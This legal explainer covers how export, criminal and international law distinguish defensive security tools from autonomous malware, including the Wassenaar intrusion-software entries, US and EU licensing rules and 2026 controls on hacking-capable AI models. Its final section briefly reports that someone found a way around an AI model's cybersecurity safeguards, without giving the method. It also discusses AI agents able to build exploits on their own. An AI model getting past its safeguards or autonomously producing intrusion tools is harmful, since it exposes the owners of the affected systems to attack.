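# How the law separates defensive cyber tools from prohibited autonomous malware

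## What the law has to tell apart

Malware is software made to act on a computer against the wishes of whoever is entitled to control it. Defensive cyber tools are programs that owners, and the specialists they hire, use to find and repair weaknesses in computers and to keep intruders out. Much of the code in the two groups does the same things, and no single statute or treaty separates them. What matters under export control law is where a program goes; under criminal law, who released it and with what permission; and under international law, what a state did with it and with what effect.

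The hardest cases involve software that operates without a person controlling it. Some of these programs copy themselves from one machine to the next, while others select their own next step. In public debate, people tend to call both kinds "autonomous malware", a phrase with no settled legal meaning.

### Flaws, exploits and permission

A flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in software that lets someone do what the owner did not intend. For example, a login page that admits anyone who leaves the password blank has a flaw. A patch is the maker's correction. An exploit is code or input that uses the flaw only to gain access. The payload is the part that produces the effect the intruder wants, such as copying files or scrambling a disk. A worm is malware that copies itself from machine to machine without a person starting each copy. It needs a way in, often an exploit, and may or may not carry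 a payload.

Intruders often want to control a program after it is installed, so they set up a command-and-control server, which sends instructions to the installed copies and receives their reports. A worm without such a server follows only the rules its author wrote into it, and the author may have no way to stop it.

In a penetration test, the owner of a system hires specialists to attack it, agrees with them in writing on which machines they may target and when, and receives a report of what they found. The testers use scanners, exploits and remote control servers, often the same published programs that criminals use.

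Defensive tools and malware overlap because defenders and intruders often need to do the same things. An owner who wants to know which of ten thousand machines lack a patch runs a scanner, a program that contacts each machine and records which software responds. An intruder looking for a victim needs the same list. The author of a patch has to run the exploit to learn whether the patch stops it. A company's technicians update staff laptops from a central server, much as an intruder would direct infected ones. The code may be identical in each case. The difference is authorisation, which means permission to access or change a system, given by its owner, a court or a statute.

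Some programs attack and defend in the same run. In 2016 DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest between machines with no human players. Each system searched its rivals' software for flaws and wrote exploits for them, while finding and patching the same kinds of flaw in its own. Tim McFarland describes these systems in a chapter of Liivoja and Väljataga's *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* (2021), a volume from NATO's cyber defence centre.

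The volume's editors conclude that labels such as "offensive" and "defensive" have no formal legal significance. They add that offensive tools are often easier for a lawyer to assess. A state usually builds one for a single operation, so the lawyer can study the target and the expected effects beforehand. A defensive system that enters an adversary's networks and picks its own targets and timing may have to operate in both peace and war, under different rules.

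### Spreading, choosing and harming

The law has to consider separately whether a program spreads by itself, whether it chooses its actions by itself, and whether it causes harm. A program can do any one of these without the others.

A worm with fixed rules and no payload only spreads. It is not designed to cause harm, but it may slow a network if its copies multiply too fast. A scanner can contact a hundred thousand machines in an afternoon without spreading, because it runs from one place and leaves no copies of itself on them.

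An automatic patching system makes its own decisions but does not spread or cause harm. It examines its owner's software, decides which program to repair first and which fix to install, and stays on machines where it has permission to be. If a person installs a wiper, a program that erases data, on one computer and starts it by hand, it destroys everything on the disk without spreading or making decisions. Real malware mixes these properties. NotPetya, the destructive worm of 2017, spread by itself and ruined data, but it followed fixed rules.

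Choice is the hardest of the three to define. Liivoja and Väljataga use a broad definition, under which a system is autonomous if it can perform some task without real-time interaction with a human operator. That definition covers Stuxnet, the worm discovered in 2010 that had entered an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, and arguably a thermostat. McFarland accepts that autonomy is a matter of degree with no sharp threshold, and illustrates the range with two common security products. Most firewalls check each piece of network traffic against a fairly static list of requirements and let it through or block it. Some intrusion prevention systems go further by assessing whether activity looks malicious, changing the firewall's settings in response and repairing damage.

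McFarland also offers a test that suits legal purposes better. People are more likely to call a system autonomous when they cannot reasonably foresee the exact steps it will take to finish its task. This supports a narrower usage, in which an autonomous program chooses its next action based on what it encounters, without a person approving each step. Under this usage, a worm that follows fixed rules, such as Stuxnet, is automatic rather than autonomous. The clearest examples of autonomous systems are AI agents, in which an AI model plans and carries out a series of actions with software tools.

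Even then, McFarland argues, autonomy is a form of human control. If a program contains the instruction to damage any database that matches a description and otherwise to keep searching, its author selected the targets by writing the description, even though the program may appear to select them. Liivoja and Väljataga conclude that the legal duties fall on people, states and international organisations, and that the proper question is whether *they* can obey the law while using the system.

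The argument is convincing for fixed rules. It is less convincing for software whose specific behaviour nobody programmed, where McFarland concedes that the control is harder to see. Someone still decided to release the program, so there is someone to hold responsible, but that person may not have known or intended what it then did. How much this matters depends on the body of law. A state can breach another's sovereignty by accident, as Liivoja and Väljataga note, but a war crimes conviction depends on knowledge and intent.

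### Five legal questions

Treaties ban some weapons as a class, including biological and chemical weapons and, for the states that joined the relevant conventions, anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. No treaty bans autonomous malware in this way. Liivoja and Väljataga found in 2021 that diplomats had not taken up the subject in either of the two obvious places to discuss it. Participants in the UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons avoided the idea of an autonomous cyber weapon. In the UN talks on information security, a chair noted in a summary that autonomous features could make technology less predictable and cause mistrust, but the participants did not treat this as changing the basic legal questions.

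A lawyer therefore has to take a program through several separate questions, and a "yes" to one does not carry over to the next.

| Question | Body of law | Whom it binds | What a breach leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| May someone transfer it abroad, or to a foreign person? | National export control law | Companies, universities and individuals who export | Fines, loss of export rights, sometimes prison |
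| May someone make or hold it? | National criminal law, partly shaped by treaties | People and, in many countries, companies | Prosecution |
| May someone release it? | National criminal law; also civil law | The same | Prosecution; claims for damages |
| May a state use it against another state in peacetime? | The UN Charter and customary international law | States | A duty to stop and make reparation; possible countermeasures by the injured state |
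| May a party to an armed conflict use it? | The law of armed conflict | States, armed groups and individual fighters | State responsibility; war crimes trials for individuals |

Countermeasures are otherwise unlawful acts that a state may take against another state to make it stop a breach. Customary law is the rules that states follow because they regard them as binding.

Two treaties shape the criminal law. Both oblige states to create offences in national law, which is what binds an individual programmer. The older is the Budapest Convention of 2001. The Council of Europe's *The Convention on Cybercrime (Budapest Convention, ETS No. 185) and its Protocols* lists 84 parties, including the United States, Japan, Brazil and Nigeria but not Russia, China or India. The newer is the UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024. It needs 40 parties to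 enter into force, according to UNODC, the UN's drugs and crime office. Viet Nam was only the third state to ratify it, in April 2026, according to Viet Nam News' *Viet Nam deposits instrument of ratification for UN convention against cybercrime*. In November, *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) still described the convention as untested. Its prospective members had failed in January to agree on rules of procedure for their conference.

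The Council of the European Union's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* (2025) shows how modern criminal law approaches this distinction. Article 7 covers intentional access to a system "without right", and Articles 9 and 10 cover damaging or altering data and seriously hindering a system. Article 11 covers making, supplying or possessing a program designed or adapted primarily for such offences, if the person intends it to be used for them. It exempts work that has no such purpose, such as "authorized testing or protection". None of these articles mentions self-copying or autonomy.

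A hypothetical program called Mender illustrates the distinction between defensive tools and prohibited malware. A security researcher writes it to fix a flaw in a popular home router. Mender finds routers with the flaw, uses the flaw to get in, installs the manufacturer's patch and sends a copy of itself to the next router. It follows fixed rules and steals nothing. But none of the owners has agreed to it, and a few old routers stop working when the patch fails.

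The exemption in Article 11 covers the researcher while she tests Mender only on routers she owns and intends to go no further. Once she plans to release it, her good motive may not help, because she intends to enter other people's systems without right. If she releases it, she commits the Article 7 offence as soon as Mender enters a stranger's router, even if the repair works perfectly. She might have a defence in some countries, because Article 7 lets states also require a dishonest or criminal intent.

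The other questions arise from different facts about the same code. Sending Mender to a colleague abroad may require an export licence even if it has never entered a router. If a government agency releases it and copies cross a border, the neighbouring state may complain that the agency violated its sovereignty. In an armed conflict, the failed routers would matter most, because many of the rules on attacks apply only to operations that could be expected to injure people or damage objects. If the researcher built a second version that used an AI model to work out a repair for each device, Mender would select its own repairs as well as spread, and she would find its behaviour harder to predict.

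### Wassenaar and Tallinn

Two texts come up constantly in answers to these questions, and neither is binding law.

States agreed on the Wassenaar Arrangement in 1995 in Wassenaar, a suburb of The Hague. It replaced COCOM, a Cold War export control body with an East–West focus. Its *About Us* page names 42 participating states, including the United States, Russia, Ukraine and India, but not China. The participants keep a common list of munitions and another of dual-use items, which are goods, programs and technologies with both civilian and military uses. The dual-use list includes certain tools connected with what the Arrangement calls "intrusion software". All decisions require consensus, so a single state can block a change.

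The WTO describes those decisions as politically binding, so a government that fails to put a new list entry into its law breaks a political promise. Legally, each state alone decides whether to allow a given export, and Privacy International's *A guide to the Wassenaar Arrangement* stresses that the lists have no effect until national law adopts them. An exporter who ships a listed program without a required licence therefore breaks national law. A state outside the Arrangement can also adopt the lists, as Israel has done by referring to them in its export statute.

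Nineteen international lawyers, led by the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE), wrote the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* and published it in 2017. The first edition, in 2013, covered the most serious cyber operations, those that amount to a use of force or take place in war. The second added the everyday incidents that fall below that level. It states how law from before the computer age applies to cyber operations, in numbered rules with commentary. Rule 4, for example, concerns violations of sovereignty. According to CCDCOE's *Tallinn Manual* page, the book represents only its authors' views, not those of NATO or any state.

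Courts may consult the writings of leading jurists to help determine the law, and government legal advisers rely heavily on the manual, partly because states have said so little. Khotcholava (2026), in *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices*, counts only 37 states that have published a position on how international law applies in cyberspace, fewer than a fifth of the UN's members. A rule in the manual carries most weight where states have endorsed it, but on many points most states have not stated a position. In 2021 the CCDCOE began a five-year revision intended to take account of states' more recent statements. The 2017 edition offers little help on self-directed software. According to Liivoja and Väljataga, it mentions the capacity for autonomous operation when it defines "worm" and "software agent" but does not examine the legal consequences.

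## Export licences for intrusion software

Anyone who exports a security program has to check whether it is on a control list. In December 2013, the Wassenaar states added items connected with "intrusion software", meaning programs that break into computers, to their dual-use list. Governments had used Western commercial products to spy on dissidents during the Arab Spring, and Privacy International and other groups had pressed the British government to restrict such sales. Britain and France then negotiated the new entries, according to *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (Hinck, 2018).

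Cyber attacks were a concern as well as surveillance. John King, a British export control official, presented the intrusion software entries in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Major changes made to the WA-LISTS 2012-2016* (2017), a set of briefing slides. He began with cyber attacks by criminal organisations and states, then turned to companies that build ready-made toolkits, which police forces also use.

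### What counts as intrusion software

To count as intrusion software, software must meet one condition about how it deals with a device's defences and another about what it does on the device.

Someone must have built or altered the program specifically so that monitoring tools miss it, or so that it can get past protective countermeasures. Monitoring tools are products that watch what happens on a device, such as antivirus programs, firewalls and intrusion detection systems. Protective countermeasures are techniques that make it safer to run code, and the definition gives data execution prevention, address space layout randomisation and sandboxing as examples. Data execution prevention stops a computer from running stored data as if it were a program. Address space layout randomisation puts the parts of a program at unpredictable places in memory, where an intruder cannot easily find them.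 Sandboxing isolates a program from the rest of the machine. The devices covered include phones and smart meters as well as ordinary computers.

The software must also do at least one of the following:

- take data from the device;
- change data belonging to the system or the user;
- alter the "standard execution path" of a program, meaning the normal order in which it carries out its instructions, so that it runs instructions from outside.

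A spy program that hides from antivirus software and copies a user's messages meets both conditions. A backup program may copy the same messages, but it is not designed to hide or to defeat a protection. Neither condition depends on the owner's permission, so an exploit can be intrusion software even when a tester uses it with a client's written consent.

Mender, the hypothetical program that enters strangers' routers to repair them, changes system data when it installs the patch, so whether it is intrusion software depends on how it gets in. If its exploit has to bypass a protection such as a sandbox, it meets the definition, even if the researcher means well. If the router has no such protection and Mender does not try to hide, it probably falls outside the definition. A destructive worm that openly logs in with factory-set passwords probably does too, since a password prompt is hard to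 describe as a technique for running code safely.

The drafters excluded several ordinary products by name because these products would otherwise meet the definition or come close. The exclusions cover hypervisors, which run and control several operating systems on one machine; debuggers, which let a programmer pause a program, inspect it and change what it does next; and reverse-engineering tools, which help a specialist work out how a program functions without its source code. They also cover digital rights management software, which restricts the copying of films and games. Software for tracking or recovering assets, such as a program that locates a stolen laptop, is excluded if it is designed for manufacturers, administrators or users to install. A hidden tracker designed for an outsider to plant would not be excluded.

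### Why the lists leave out the malware itself

A program that meets the definition is still not on the list. The states used the definition as a reference point for three other entries, all in Category 4, which deals with computers:

| Wassenaar entry | EU and US number | What it controls, in its current wording |
|---|---|---|
| 4.A.5 | 4A005 | Systems and equipment specially designed or modified to generate, command and control, or deliver intrusion software |
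| 4.D.4 | 4D004 | Software specially designed or modified for the same purposes |
| 4.E.1.c | 4E001.c | Technology for developing intrusion software |

"Technology" here means the specific information someone needs to develop, produce or use a product. It can take the form of diagrams, manuals or training.

King gave two reasons for leaving out the malware. Each instance of intrusion software is different, which makes it hard to list. And if the lists did control it, any infected computer could lead to an export violation. A business traveller whose laptop contained spyware would have exported a controlled item by flying abroad. *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software ...* (Bratus, Capelis and colleagues, 2014) offers another likely reason, that a control on malware would have discouraged researchers from sending each other samples.

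Under this design, no listed item crosses the border when a worm copies itself into a foreign country. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that licenses dual-use exports under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), confirms this for the United States in its *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs*. Its rule does not control the release of an exploit to a computer abroad. The regulations also do not cover services, so hacking falls under them only if someone also exports a controlled tool or controlled information. Releasing the worm may well be a crime, but usually under other laws.

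The US Bureau classes a program that is itself intrusion software only as intrusion software, even if it also generates, commands or delivers other intrusion software. A worm is therefore not a delivery tool under 4.D.4 for US purposes, although it delivers copies of itself. The EU's entry has no equivalent statement, but King's slides list malware samples among the items that are not controlled. In the United States, a worm made for military use may count as a defence article under the stricter regulations on arms exports.

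The definition of intrusion software and the three control entries do not use self-propagation or autonomy as a criterion. The Wassenaar states do use autonomy in the controls on drones, where the 2017 slides show autonomous flight control and navigation as one of the features that bring an aircraft onto the list. A console that a person operates by hand falls under 4.D.4 if it is specially designed to deliver exploits of the relevant kind. An AI agent specially designed for that job falls under the same entry, and its ability to plan does not affect the classification.

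### The dispute over the 2013 wording

The original entries were wider than the current ones. They covered tools for the "generation, operation or delivery of, or communication with" intrusion software and had no exemption for people who report or repair flaws.

Bratus and colleagues argued that the definition failed to distinguish a technique from one of its uses. They wrote that altering a program's execution path is a normal part of software engineering, and that antivirus products, remote management tools and operating systems all do it. Engineers patch, monitor and debug software with Microsoft's Detours library, whose purpose is to intercept and redirect running programs. BlackIce, which they describe as the first personal firewall for Windows, installed itself by changing how Windows ran. A short list of exclusions could not protect all such products.

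A defender of the text could answer that software must do more than alter an execution path; it must also be designed to evade monitoring or defeat a protection. That answer works better for Detours than for security products that have to bypass a system's own safeguards to work. Hinck reports that Symantec, FireEye and other security firms made a similar complaint in the later US debate. They feared the definition would cover their products, which "hook" into a system and modify its code.

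The more serious objection concerned the two-step design. Leaving malware samples off the list was meant to let researchers communicate freely. But Bratus and colleagues argued that researchers also need to exchange the tools and recipes that automatically find flaws and build exploits, which the entries controlled. They considered automatic exploit generation the most promising way to decide which flaws to fix first. A program that produces a working exploit for a flaw shows that the flaw is dangerous, but it also generates intrusion software.

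One proposal was to replace intrusion software with "exfiltration software", meaning, roughly, software designed to send out data without the informed permission of the people entitled to give it. Spyware has to send data to whoever is spying, so this definition would have matched the aim of protecting dissidents quite closely. But it would not have covered a kit for building destructive worms that erase data without sending any out, even though attacks by criminals and states were part of King's explanation for the controls.

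#### The failed US proposal

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) proposed in May 2015 to add the entries to US law. Exporters would have needed a licence for every destination except Canada. Almost none of the usual exceptions would have applied, apart from some for exports to or on behalf of the US government. The Bureau could have asked applicants for the source code behind the controlled functions. By default, it would have refused licences for products with rootkit or zero-day capabilities. A rootkit hides malware inside a system, and a zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the maker has not yet patched.

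The proposal also treated unpublished research on vulnerabilities and how to exploit them as controlled technology, which would have affected people who don't sell anything. US law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the country as a "deemed export", so an American company might have needed a licence before one of its engineers could discuss an exploit with a foreign colleague in the same office.

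The Bureau of Industry and Security received almost 300 comments on its proposal. Its later *Information Security Controls* (2021) grouped the criticism into three main complaints: that the entries were too broad and technically inaccurate, that they would require too many licences for legitimate business, and that the control on technology could cripple security research. Privacy International supported controls, but its *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015) warned that the proposal lacked strong and clear protections for research.

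The Commerce Department withdrew the proposal and sought to renegotiate the controls with the other Wassenaar states. In March 2016 Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker announced that the United States would try to have the intrusion software controls removed. That December US negotiators failed to win agreement even on narrower language, because every other member had to consent. The members agreed to narrower language a year later.

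#### What changed in 2017

The states made three substantial changes in December 2017. One changed "operation" and "communication with" to "command and control" in the entries on systems and software. A defender's program that exchanges messages with malware to study it communicates with intrusion software, but it is not designed to take command of a victim's machine.

They also added a note on software updates to 4.D.4. The entry does not control software specially designed and limited to provide updates, as long as the update operates only with the authorisation of the system's owner or administrator and the result is not itself intrusion software or a tool for generating, commanding or delivering it. Permission therefore does matter in this part of export control. The note can cover a manufacturer's patching system but not Mender, which installs its patches without asking anyone.

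The most important change for researchers exempted "vulnerability disclosure" and "cyber incident response" from the controls on technology. Vulnerability disclosure means identifying or reporting a flaw to the people responsible for getting it fixed, or analysing it with them, in order to resolve it. Cyber incident response means exchanging necessary information about a security incident with the people responsible for dealing with it. A researcher in Texas therefore needs no licence to send a manufacturer in Korea a full account of how to exploit its router, and the manufacturer needs none to reply with questions. National authorities can still check that exporters are using the exemption properly.

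These changes dealt with most of the complaint about reporting flaws and part of the complaint about breadth, but the definition of intrusion software stayed the same. Hinck observed soon afterwards that it was unclear how the new language helped legitimate security tools unrelated to disclosure or incident response.

The exemption also has limits that matter to the critics of 2014. It covers technology but not software, so a tool that generates exploits automatically remains under 4.D.4. The recipient must be responsible for a repair, so two researchers in different countries who compare unpublished exploit techniques out of general interest do not qualify.

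Publication gives researchers wider protection. The lists do not control software or technology "in the public domain", which means available with no restrictions on further dissemination other than copyright. This weakens the claim by Bratus and colleagues that the definitions would restrain the publication of research. The harder cases come before publication, when a researcher wants to send an unfinished tool to a co-author abroad. The US regulations can treat work as "fundamental research" if the researchers intend to publish the results, but that is a national rule with its own conditions.

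#### The lists today

The 2017 wording is still in force in the EU. The European Union (2025) published its current control list in November 2025 with the same definition, three entries and notes. According to the European Commission's *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025), that version follows the Wassenaar list of December 2024. Wassenaar published a newer list on 5 December 2025, according to the Chaudfontaine Newsletter (2025), an export control bulletin from the University of Liège.

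The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) highlights changes concerning lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites, among other items. It mentions neither intrusion software nor AI, but it is a summary, so there may have been smaller edits or proposals that failed to win consensus. The participating states scheduled their next plenary for December 2026. The EU list has an entry for computers with very fast chips, but it depends on processing performance, not on what the software can do. The US orders and drafts of 2026 on AI models that can hack are separate from these entries.

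### How US licensing works

The United States put the revised entries into its regulations in October 2021, eight years after the original agreement. This time the Bureau created a licence exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), which lets an exporter send listed items without applying for a licence under certain conditions. The current text, in the eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*, dates from May 2022. An exporter can treat it as four questions, about the item, destination, end user and end use.

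The exporter first checks whether the regulations apply to the item. They do not cover published software and technology. If the item is unpublished, the exporter looks for it under 4A005, 4D004, 4E001.c and some related entries, which together cover what the Bureau calls "cybersecurity items". Items that are subject to the regulations but not on the control list are known as EAR99 and usually need no licence, unless they are going to an embargoed country or a blacklisted recipient, or are for a forbidden purpose.

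Other controls can take precedence. If a finished product contains certain encryption functions, it stays under the older encryption entries. If it is also controlled as equipment for "surreptitious listening", the stricter rules on that equipment apply, which require a licence for every destination.

ACE is not available for countries in the Bureau's groups E:1 and E:2, regardless of the end user or purpose. These groups cover embargoed states and those that the US government designates as supporters of terrorism.

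**End user.** For other countries, the answer depends on who will receive the item. The Bureau places countries that raise particular concerns in groups D:1 to D:5. Group D:1, for national security, includes China. A country can be in several groups, and some friendly states are in at least one. Israel is in D:2 to D:4, Taiwan in D:3 and Cyprus in D:5. For items connected with intrusion software, ACE works as follows:

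| Recipient | Country in D:1 or D:5 | Country only in D:2, D:3 or D:4 | Country in none of the D or E groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government end user | No, with narrow exceptions | No, with narrow exceptions | Yes |
| US subsidiary, bank or other financial firm, insurer, civil health institution | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Any other private recipient | Only for vulnerability disclosure or incident response | Yes | Yes |

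The narrow exceptions apply to Israel, Taiwan and Cyprus. An exporter may send these countries' national incident response teams what they need to handle incidents, disclose vulnerabilities or support investigations. It may also send police and courts there digital traces of an attack, such as one on a bank.

"Government end user" is a broad term that includes local authorities, state research institutes and anyone acting on a government's behalf. It also covers utilities, airports and railways in which a government holds at least 25 percent of the voting shares or can appoint most of the board. In one of the Bureau's examples, an American specialist trains the security staff of a corporate partner in a D:1 country. ACE would cover the partner's staff, but if officials from that country and consultants who work for them also attend, the specialist may need a licence before releasing controlled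 software or information at the session.

ACE is somewhat less restrictive for deemed exports. An American company can show controlled source code to an employee from a D:1 country who works in its US office, provided the employee is not acting for a government in one of the D groups. It cannot use ACE to show the code to a national of an E:1 or E:2 country.

**End use.** An approved recipient in a friendly country is not enough if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item to affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system "without authorization by the owner, operator, or administrator". This rule is the closest US export law comes to distinguishing a penetration test from a break-in. It depends on what the exporter knew when it sent the item, whereas a criminal court would look at what the user later did.

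The Bureau expected the new rule to produce only 170 more licence applications a year, 50 of them from the new intrusion software entries. It estimated that about 1,010 shipments under those entries would qualify for ACE. These figures are rough because there was no trade data for entries that did not yet exist, so the Bureau extrapolated from general figures for computing and telecoms exports. They still show how far it had moved from the 2015 proposal, which would have required a licence for nearly all of those shipments.

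### The EU regulation and its catch-all

The main EU law is the dual-use regulation, Regulation 2021/821. It adopts the Wassenaar standards, adds to them and makes them directly applicable in every member state, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026). Exporting an item under 4A005, 4D004 or 4E001.c from the EU requires an authorisation. The EU list contains the 2017 exemptions but no equivalent of ACE. Only a general authorisation or the national licensing authority can ease the requirements for particular destinations or customers.

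Article 5 of the regulation goes further than Wassenaar, with a "catch-all" for cyber-surveillance items that are not on the list. Cyber-surveillance items are dual-use items specially designed for the covert surveillance of people by monitoring, extracting, collecting or analysing data from information and telecommunications systems. An exporter that is aware that an unlisted item is intended for internal repression, or for serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law, must notify the authorities (Cassidy Levy Kent, *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Cyber-Surveillance Exporters*). The authorities can then require a licence that the item would not otherwise have needed.

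A seller can design a product to fall just outside an entry on any technical list, and the catch-all compensates for this. It also takes account of the customer's intentions, which are not part of the definition of intrusion software. In October 2024 the European Commission issued guidelines on Article 5, which according to SIPRI mainly clarify when an exporter should alert the authorities.

However, Article 5 does little about destructive malware. In the regulation's preamble, the European Union (2021) described the danger as covert surveillance of people and considered that products used purely for network security do not generally pose it. The law firm Akin's summary, *Guidelines on the Export of Cyber-surveillance Items Under Article 5*, places intrusion software that modifies systems outside the category of cyber-surveillance items. A kit for building wipers would therefore have to be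 controlled under 4A005 or 4D004, because it is not designed for surveillance.

### Four products under the rules

A debugger is designed to interrupt programs and change what they do, and a user can use it to run instructions that the program's author never wrote. A company that sells one abroad is still not exporting intrusion software, because the definition excludes debuggers. According to King's slides, the lists also do not control tools, software or technology specifically for these excluded products.

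That leaves 4D004, which covers software specially designed to generate intrusion software. An ordinary debugger is not specially designed for that purpose, because exploit writers and other programmers all use debuggers routinely. In the United States the product would normally be EAR99, unless it has some other listed feature such as controlled encryption. The answer might change if the company added a module that turns flaws into working exploits able to defeat a device's protections. The module would look like a tool for generating intrusion software, and selling it with a debugger would probably not exempt it.

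An American company sells a penetration-testing framework that builds payloads, gets them past antivirus software and gives the tester a console for controlling the machines they reach. Testers use it only on the systems of clients who have hired them, but it still falls under 4D004 because the entry depends on what the software is specially designed to do. King gave penetration-testing software as an example of a controlled item.

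The Bureau does not control port scanners, which identify the services a machine offers, or packet sniffers, which record network traffic. It also does not control vulnerability scanners that find flaws without exploiting them and extracting data, or testing tools that are not designed to avoid detection.

Many commercial frameworks encrypt their traffic or crack passwords, and in the United States those functions keep the finished product under the encryption entry 5D002, which has its own licence exception. A company might once have used that exception to avoid ACE's end-use restriction. In 2022 the Bureau added the same restriction to the encryption exception to close this loophole, according to Mondaq's *BIS revises export controls on cybersecurity items used for malicious cyber activity*.

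If the framework has no such encryption, the company relies on ACE. It can sell to a bank in France without a licence. It can sell to a private consultancy in China only for vulnerability disclosure or incident response, and the Bureau does not consider a general wish to improve the customer's security sufficient. It would normally need a licence to sell to an Israeli ministry.

Installing a copy of the framework on a foreign client's network can be an export, but running it against that network from a server in the United States is not. A tester who takes it abroad on a laptop for a short job may qualify for another exception, for tools of the trade.

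A European seller would need an authorisation under 4D004 for the same framework. If either company released the whole program as open source, the controls would no longer apply to it. This protects open research, but it also means that export control cannot keep a published tool away from a hostile government.

An antivirus company in the United States captures a new worm and sends a copy to a company in Japan so that both can update their products to recognise it. The worm is intrusion software because it hides from monitoring tools and changes data. It is not a listed item, for the reasons King gave, so the American firm needs no licence under these entries, even if the worm can spread to thousands of machines or choose its own targets. The firm has good reason to keep the sample from escaping, but the export list does not require it to.

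A file sent with the sample is not controlled if it gives only a general warning about the attackers' methods or about which products are vulnerable. Detailed instructions for building such a worm could be controlled as technology under 4E001.c, but the exemption for incident response covers them if the recipient is responsible for handling the incident.

The firms may also have found the builder, the program that criminals used to produce new versions of the worm. The builder generates intrusion software, so it falls under 4D004 and the exemption for technology does not apply. The American firm can use ACE to send it to a private recipient who needs it for incident response, even in China. A European firm would need an authorisation to send an unpublished builder to the same recipient, because the EU's list exempts only technology for this purpose. The 2014 complaint still holds here, since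 defenders can exchange the malware more freely than the tools they need to understand where it came from.

A company sells a foreign police force a server and software that place a hidden program on suspects' phones, send it instructions and collect their messages. The server falls under 4A005 and its software under 4D004. The Wassenaar states had a very similar product in mind. King's first example of a controlled item was a commercial malware toolkit for law enforcement, designed to extract information from a suspect's computer undetected by antivirus programs.

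In the United States, the company should first check the rules on surreptitious listening. If they apply to the product, it needs a licence for every destination, and ACE is irrelevant. If they do not, the company cannot use ACE for sales to any country in the D groups, because the police force is a government end user. The exception for digital traces of an attack would not cover sales to Israel, Taiwan or Cyprus, because a command server is not evidence of an incident.

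A police force in a country outside those groups passes the test for end users, but the company must also consider end use. The company knows that the police will enter phones without telling their owners. A court may have issued a warrant, which can count as authorisation under criminal law. But ACE refers only to authorisation by the system's owner, operator or administrator. Read literally, ACE does not cover the sale even if every search is lawful in the buyer's country, so the company should apply for a licence.

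In the EU the company needs an authorisation because the server and its software are listed, so the catch-all does not apply. The catch-all could apply if the company redesigned the product to monitor people covertly without meeting the definition of intrusion software. The company would then have to notify the authorities if it knew that the police force intended to use the product for internal repression.

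## Export controls on AI models that can hack

The Wassenaar entries on intrusion software cover tools specially designed to build, control or deliver it. General-purpose AI models are not designed solely for that purpose, but the strongest ones can find a flaw in a program and write a working exploit for it. In 2026 both the United States and China tried to bring such models under export control. The US government sent one company a private letter containing demands, which it lifted within three weeks. China published a draft addition to its list of controlled technologies.

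Under both approaches, much depends on how a developer supplies a model. A hosted model runs on computers the developer controls, and customers send it requests over the internet through an app or an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. The developer can instead hand over the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run and change the model. A model is open-weight if the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download.

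### The US order of June 2026

In April 2026 the US company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026), a paper by Anthropic's own researchers, describes it as the first AI model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. Anthropic gave access only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Mythos 5 followed, along with Fable 5, a general-use version that Anthropic had blocked from carrying out cybersecurity tasks.

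On 12 June, shortly after that release, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. According to a Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), he required the company to get a licence before transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The requirement included deemed exports, so it applied to most foreign nationals in the United States, including members of Anthropic's staff. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

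Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so late that evening it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, Lutnick acted after Amazon warned the government that someone had found a way around the models' safeguards.

Anthropic objected that a narrow bypass did not justify "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Its technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June. Three days later, four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions about his legal basis and evidence, in a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026).

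Lutnick partly relented on 26 June. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, or to its own foreign staff. Anthropic described them as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 stayed under the order, so for a few days the public could not use it, even though it had more restrictions than the Mythos 5 model available to approved users. Axios reported that Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time.

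On 30 June Anthropic announced that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls on both models, and said it would begin restoring access the next day. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, reproduced the notice. Cody (2026) writes in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* that the department lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards.

### The two legal grounds

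Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security privately tells a company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. Commerce has fairly regularly sent such letters to exporters of chips and chipmaking equipment, naming particular customers, and has often followed them with public restrictions. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of Lutnick's letter unprecedented.

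One of the two provisions Lutnick cited was 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It authorises interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. The House members asked whether Commerce had first completed the interagency and public notice process that the same section requires for identifying such a technology.

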